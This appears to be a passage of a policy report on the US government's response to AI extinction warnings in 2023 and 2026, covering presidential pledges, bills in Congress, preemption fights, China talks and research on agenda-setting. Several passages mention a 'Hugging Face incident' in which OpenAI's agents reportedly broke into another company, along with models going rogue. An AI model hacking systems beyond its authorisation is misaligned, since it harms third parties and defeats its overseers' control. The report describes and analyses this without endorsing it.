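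Committees publish their witness lists, so researchers could fairly easily count the witnesses at every AI hearing since 2023. They would learn more by also recording what each witness warned about and what members asked in reply. For example, Clark and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI before they came to Congress, and a table of affiliations alone would not show most of the differences between them.

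## What governments did after the warnings

The American government responded to the warnings of 2023 and 2026 in much the same way. Each time, the president obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies within a few months, and Congress discussed binding rules but passed none. The second response is still under way, because Democrats won the November midterms and take control of Congress in January 2027.

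### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a preregistered experiment to test what makes legislators pay attention to AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed webinar invitations to more than 7,300 state legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*).

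The researchers randomly assigned each office to receive one of six emails. The emails told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

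Offices sent expert information engaged 28% more than the control group, and those sent stories engaged 34% more. These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices may have been small. If each group had 2,430 offices and 5% of the control group engaged, that would be about 122 control offices, compared with 156 for expert information and 163 for stories. A gap of seven offices could easily be due to chance, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information.

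The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true for both parties. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. A Penn State study of messages about substance use, described in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (Brennen, 2025), had a similar finding about stories.

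Clicks are weak evidence of how legislators would vote, and a legislator's assistant may have done the clicking. The stories were about rivalry and a wrongful arrest, so the experiment also doesn't show how legislators would react to a warning about extinction.

Ordinary people can also get lawmakers' attention. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. He used a statistical model to test whether public discussion helped predict what Congress said later, beyond what Congress's own earlier messages predicted. It did when the public was discussing AI's economic effects, but not when it was discussing ethics.

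Tweets are a poor sample of public opinion, and both groups may have been reacting to the same news, with Congress a little slower. Still, the result suggests that fear of losing work would move Congress more than fear of losing control of AI. State lawmakers take cues from national politicians as well as their own constituents, especially politically active party supporters, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025). If this applies to AI, a president who calls the danger a hoax can influence state lawmakers too.

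### The response to the 2023 warnings

In 2023 governments moved quickly. Eight days after the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. In July, seven American companies promised President Biden, among other things, to let outsiders test their models. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models, and to share the results of their safety tests.

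Fiction may have helped prompt government action. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and that it gave him many more reasons to worry.

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park. It said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting both China and the United States to sign was a diplomatic achievement, but the declaration wasn't binding. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the United States announced one of its own.

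Biden's order was easy to undo, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A month later, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at a follow-up summit in Paris. Britain also renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which still tests models.

In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group set up by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and putting safeguards in place. The group left it to the Senate's committees to write the laws. There was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

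The most durable American rules came from the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy across the country and abroad.

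The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or preempt, state laws like this one. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) recounts that two attempts in Congress had failed before the White House published its own framework in March 2026. It calls for a national standard that would be "minimally burdensome" to AI companies.

### From "hoax" to task force

Trump rejected the September 2026 slowdown call within days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On Monday 14 September, two days after the call, he posted repeatedly that the risks were a hoax. He called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was enough of a guardrail himself (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

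Other leading Republicans were less combative. Vice President JD Vance expressed caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the responsibility on the companies. When asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

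Yet by the end of September, Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies and got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI to sign a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal safety controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. "Morally binding" presumably means that a company would face embarrassment but no fine for breaking its commitments.

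On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of vital infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

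The joint commitment originally had no deadlines. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the task force met with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

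In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract. The pledges are a weaker version of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, and none of the commitments with deadlines limits the speed of development. Even so, the president, who had called the risks a hoax, was now asking companies to guard against them.

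The administration had also used tougher methods before September. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An executive order that month had called for voluntary government access to top models before release and said that it was not creating a licence. Still, the withdrawal showed that the government could take a model off the market without a new law from Congress.

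### The bills in Congress

Democrats wanted a stronger response. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI on 15 September, the day before Bernie Sanders's briefing for senators. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election, called for sweeping action, and Barack Obama urged anyone thinking of running for president to have a "very clear plan". A few Republicans also broke with Trump. In the second week of September, Josh Hawley opened an investigation into how OpenAI's models had hacked another company. In October Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

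The table shows the main bills as they stood in early December.

| Bill | Main backers | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders | Unveiled in September, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, original version | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin (Republicans) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and override state laws | Introduced on 23 July, not passed |
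| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan | Have independent bodies evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards and no preemption | Published, without Obernolte as a formal backer |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced around the start of December |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards | Discussion draft |

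The Sanders–Casar bill carries a penalty similar to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. It is the closest bill in Congress to the 2025 superintelligence statement, although that statement would have allowed the ban to end once scientists and the public agreed.

The original FRONTIER Act is much milder. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer, and its sponsors say they want uniform national rules instead of differing state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

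*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newest proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

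The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use to develop them. The government could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill passed. Daniel Kokotajlo told senators there was about an even chance that Anthropic and OpenAI would automate all their AI research by the end of 2028. For most of the measures to be in force by then, the bill would have to pass by mid-2027.

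These bills have little time left. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Only the SAFE AI Act currently has backers from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican.

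### Talks with China and laws elsewhere

Trump's administration talked to China about AI while rejecting a slowdown at home. In September, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed rogue AI agents and the danger of terrorists or other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. The United States then planned to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Within days, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

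Trump sounded more open after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. He said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while in China's account, AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither phrase commits anyone to a particular test or limit. By early December, the two governments had made much more progress on talking about incidents than on preventing them.

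The European Union already had binding rules before the September call. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The law's timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining these developers in August 2026. An American company that breaks its joint commitment to Trump faces no equivalent penalty, though it may have to follow the European rules if it sells its models in the EU.

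The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the first famous warnings, so the warnings don't fully explain the law. The original text mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations in 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and those warnings were in the news.

Britain relied more on expertise than on law. Its institute gave the government staff who could test models, which is useful even without a legal power to block those models. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, although its rules are also designed to control political speech. A government can therefore regulate AI strictly without sharing the worries of the people who signed the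 extinction statement.

### Why officials say they won't act

Bessent said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese", and warned that Chinese models could be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but without guardrails. If so, American restraint would let China, the less careful developer, take the lead. This is a serious objection to a long American pause, but a weaker one to audits or incident reports, which would take a large company little time.

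It also supports negotiation. American law can't put guardrails on Chinese models, so if those models are dangerous, the United States needs either an agreement with China or a good defence. Amodei's plan called for an agreement that each side could verify. The hardest question is whether anyone can reliably check how fast a rival government is developing AI, and none of the bills can settle it.

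**The companies have selfish motives.** *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump, in his posts on 14 September, asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. It is a fair question that many Americans share. But lawmakers don't have to trust Amodei to learn from the Hugging Face incident, since independent investigators have described what OpenAI's agents did. They can also write rules that fall mainly on the companies asking for them, as in the FRONTIER Act, which exempts smaller developers or goes easier on them.

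Suspicion is more useful when applied to particular clauses. Preemption, for instance, would spare companies from dealing with 50 sets of state laws even if the federal rules turned out to be weak. When Obernolte and Trahan's first draft appeared in June with three years of preemption, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

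Several proposals were already public on 3 October, when Bessent complained of "alarmism without solutions" from some people in AI and said that this was not leadership, as Stan reports. Amodei had published his three-step plan. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called for mandatory incident reports, guaranteed access for independent auditors working with government examiners, and binding standards for risky tests inside companies in *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had been before Congress for ten weeks.

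Nobody has a proven way to make superhuman AI safe, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said his own company doesn't have one. This is a better version of Bessent's complaint, but it is a poor reason to do nothing. Governments restrict research on dangerous viruses even though nobody can guarantee that a laboratory will never leak.

Bessent's other answer was that worried companies should slow down. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whether the other slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem. Companies can't easily solve it with a private agreement, because plaintiffs have already sued four of them under antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg would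 dispute the numbers, since he thinks liability already makes careless racing unprofitable. If he is right, companies don't need a rule.

**Congress has struggled to pass AI legislation.** Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked whether Congress had managed election security or even a budget. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he said. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

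Congress and the White House have acted quickly in emergencies such as the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, but by then people were already losing their savings or their lives. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Waiting that long is wasteful but survivable when the problem is an ordinary one. People who fear extinction from AI think the first such emergency could kill everyone.

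Preemption makes the deadlock worse. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws, while the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer insisted that no compromise was possible without preemption. By December, all three leading proposals had dropped preemption. Dropping it should unite Democrats but may lose them the Republican votes they need. Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act is an early sign of this.

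### Warnings, incidents or voters?

Warnings from experts, the Hugging Face incident, and voters' worries before an election might have caused the government activity in 2026. The order of events helps rule out some simple explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan's draft becomes public |
| 22 July | Newspapers are reporting the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act |
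| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei, Altman and Musk call for a slowdown |
| 14 September | Trump calls the risks a hoax |
| 23 September | Sanders unveils the superintelligence ban |
| 30 September | News of the companies' joint commitment |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 3 December | The White House sets deadlines, in the same week as the new bills |

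The September warnings can't have caused the FRONTIER Act, because Obernolte introduced it seven weeks before Coxon resigned. The break-in can't have been its main cause either. The bill appeared just after news of the break-in, but Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Staff would also have needed more time to draft a national system of audits. The break-in may have affected when the bill came out or how much attention it received.

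Hawley's investigation is more clearly connected to the incident, since it was about the break-in. But he opened it about seven weeks after the news broke, in the same week that Coxon resigned. By then, OpenAI and independent investigators had also published detailed reports, which gave him more to investigate. The reports or the resignation may have prompted him to open it when he did.

American officials have not always reacted to events like this. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff's study of early US policy on AI, found minimal attention to focusing events (sudden, visible events that draw attention to a problem) about social and ethical harm. General statements about ethics also often failed to lead to specific policies. Senators may have found the break-in easier to act on than, for example, biased hiring software, because it looked like a crime and had a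 known culprit and victim.

Nobody involved has given a reliable account of why Trump changed his approach. He may have been responding to voters, to the heads of the companies or to his own advisers. He went from calling the issue a hoax to supporting a task force in three weeks, with an election a month away and polls showing that most Americans, including many of his own supporters, were worried. But those polls also showed that few people would base their vote on it. Trump met the heads of the companies during the same period, and a voluntary pledge suited them better than most of the bills.

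The election probably explains some of the bills. Democrats were already preparing proposals in October because they expected to win, and some feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before losing control. The December bills appeared a month after the election, when Democrats knew they would soon run the committees. That would have given them a reason to publish detailed plans even if Coxon had kept his job.

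The content of the bills is better evidence than their dates. The original FRONTIER Act includes audits and incident reports but no limit on how quickly AI capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act would set such a limit and put evaluators inside companies, which are two of the main ideas in Amodei's plan. Its drafters may have got these ideas from Amodei, from the employees who had asked in July for tools to slow automated research, or from researchers who advised both. In each case the ideas came from people who work on AI. There is no sign that voters had asked for limits on recursive self-improvement, although their general unease may have made it safer for politicians to propose them.

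In 2023, before any AI system had broken into another company, governments produced a summit, promises and an executive order within about five months of the extinction statement, so that kind of action doesn't require a serious incident. But ChatGPT had just become famous, and governments might have acted on AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments tend to act when three things come together: a problem that people recognise, a solution that someone has already prepared, and favourable politics. On this view, the incident, the draft bills and the election could each have been necessary but not enough. If so, asking which one caused the response would be a mistake. The order of events fits Kingdon's theory well, but so much happened between July and November that it would also fit several others.

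Researchers could learn more by interviewing the staff who wrote the bills and comparing successive drafts to see which passages changed after 8 September and after 12 September. They could also repeat Schiff and Schiff's experiment with a story about the Hugging Face incident in some emails and a warning from AI scientists in others. Partisanship would be harder to ignore now than in 2021, because a president has told his party that the danger is a hoax. Early AI policymaking had looked bipartisan, as Schiff notes in *How new issues become polarized*, a study that includes a survey of 129 state legislators.
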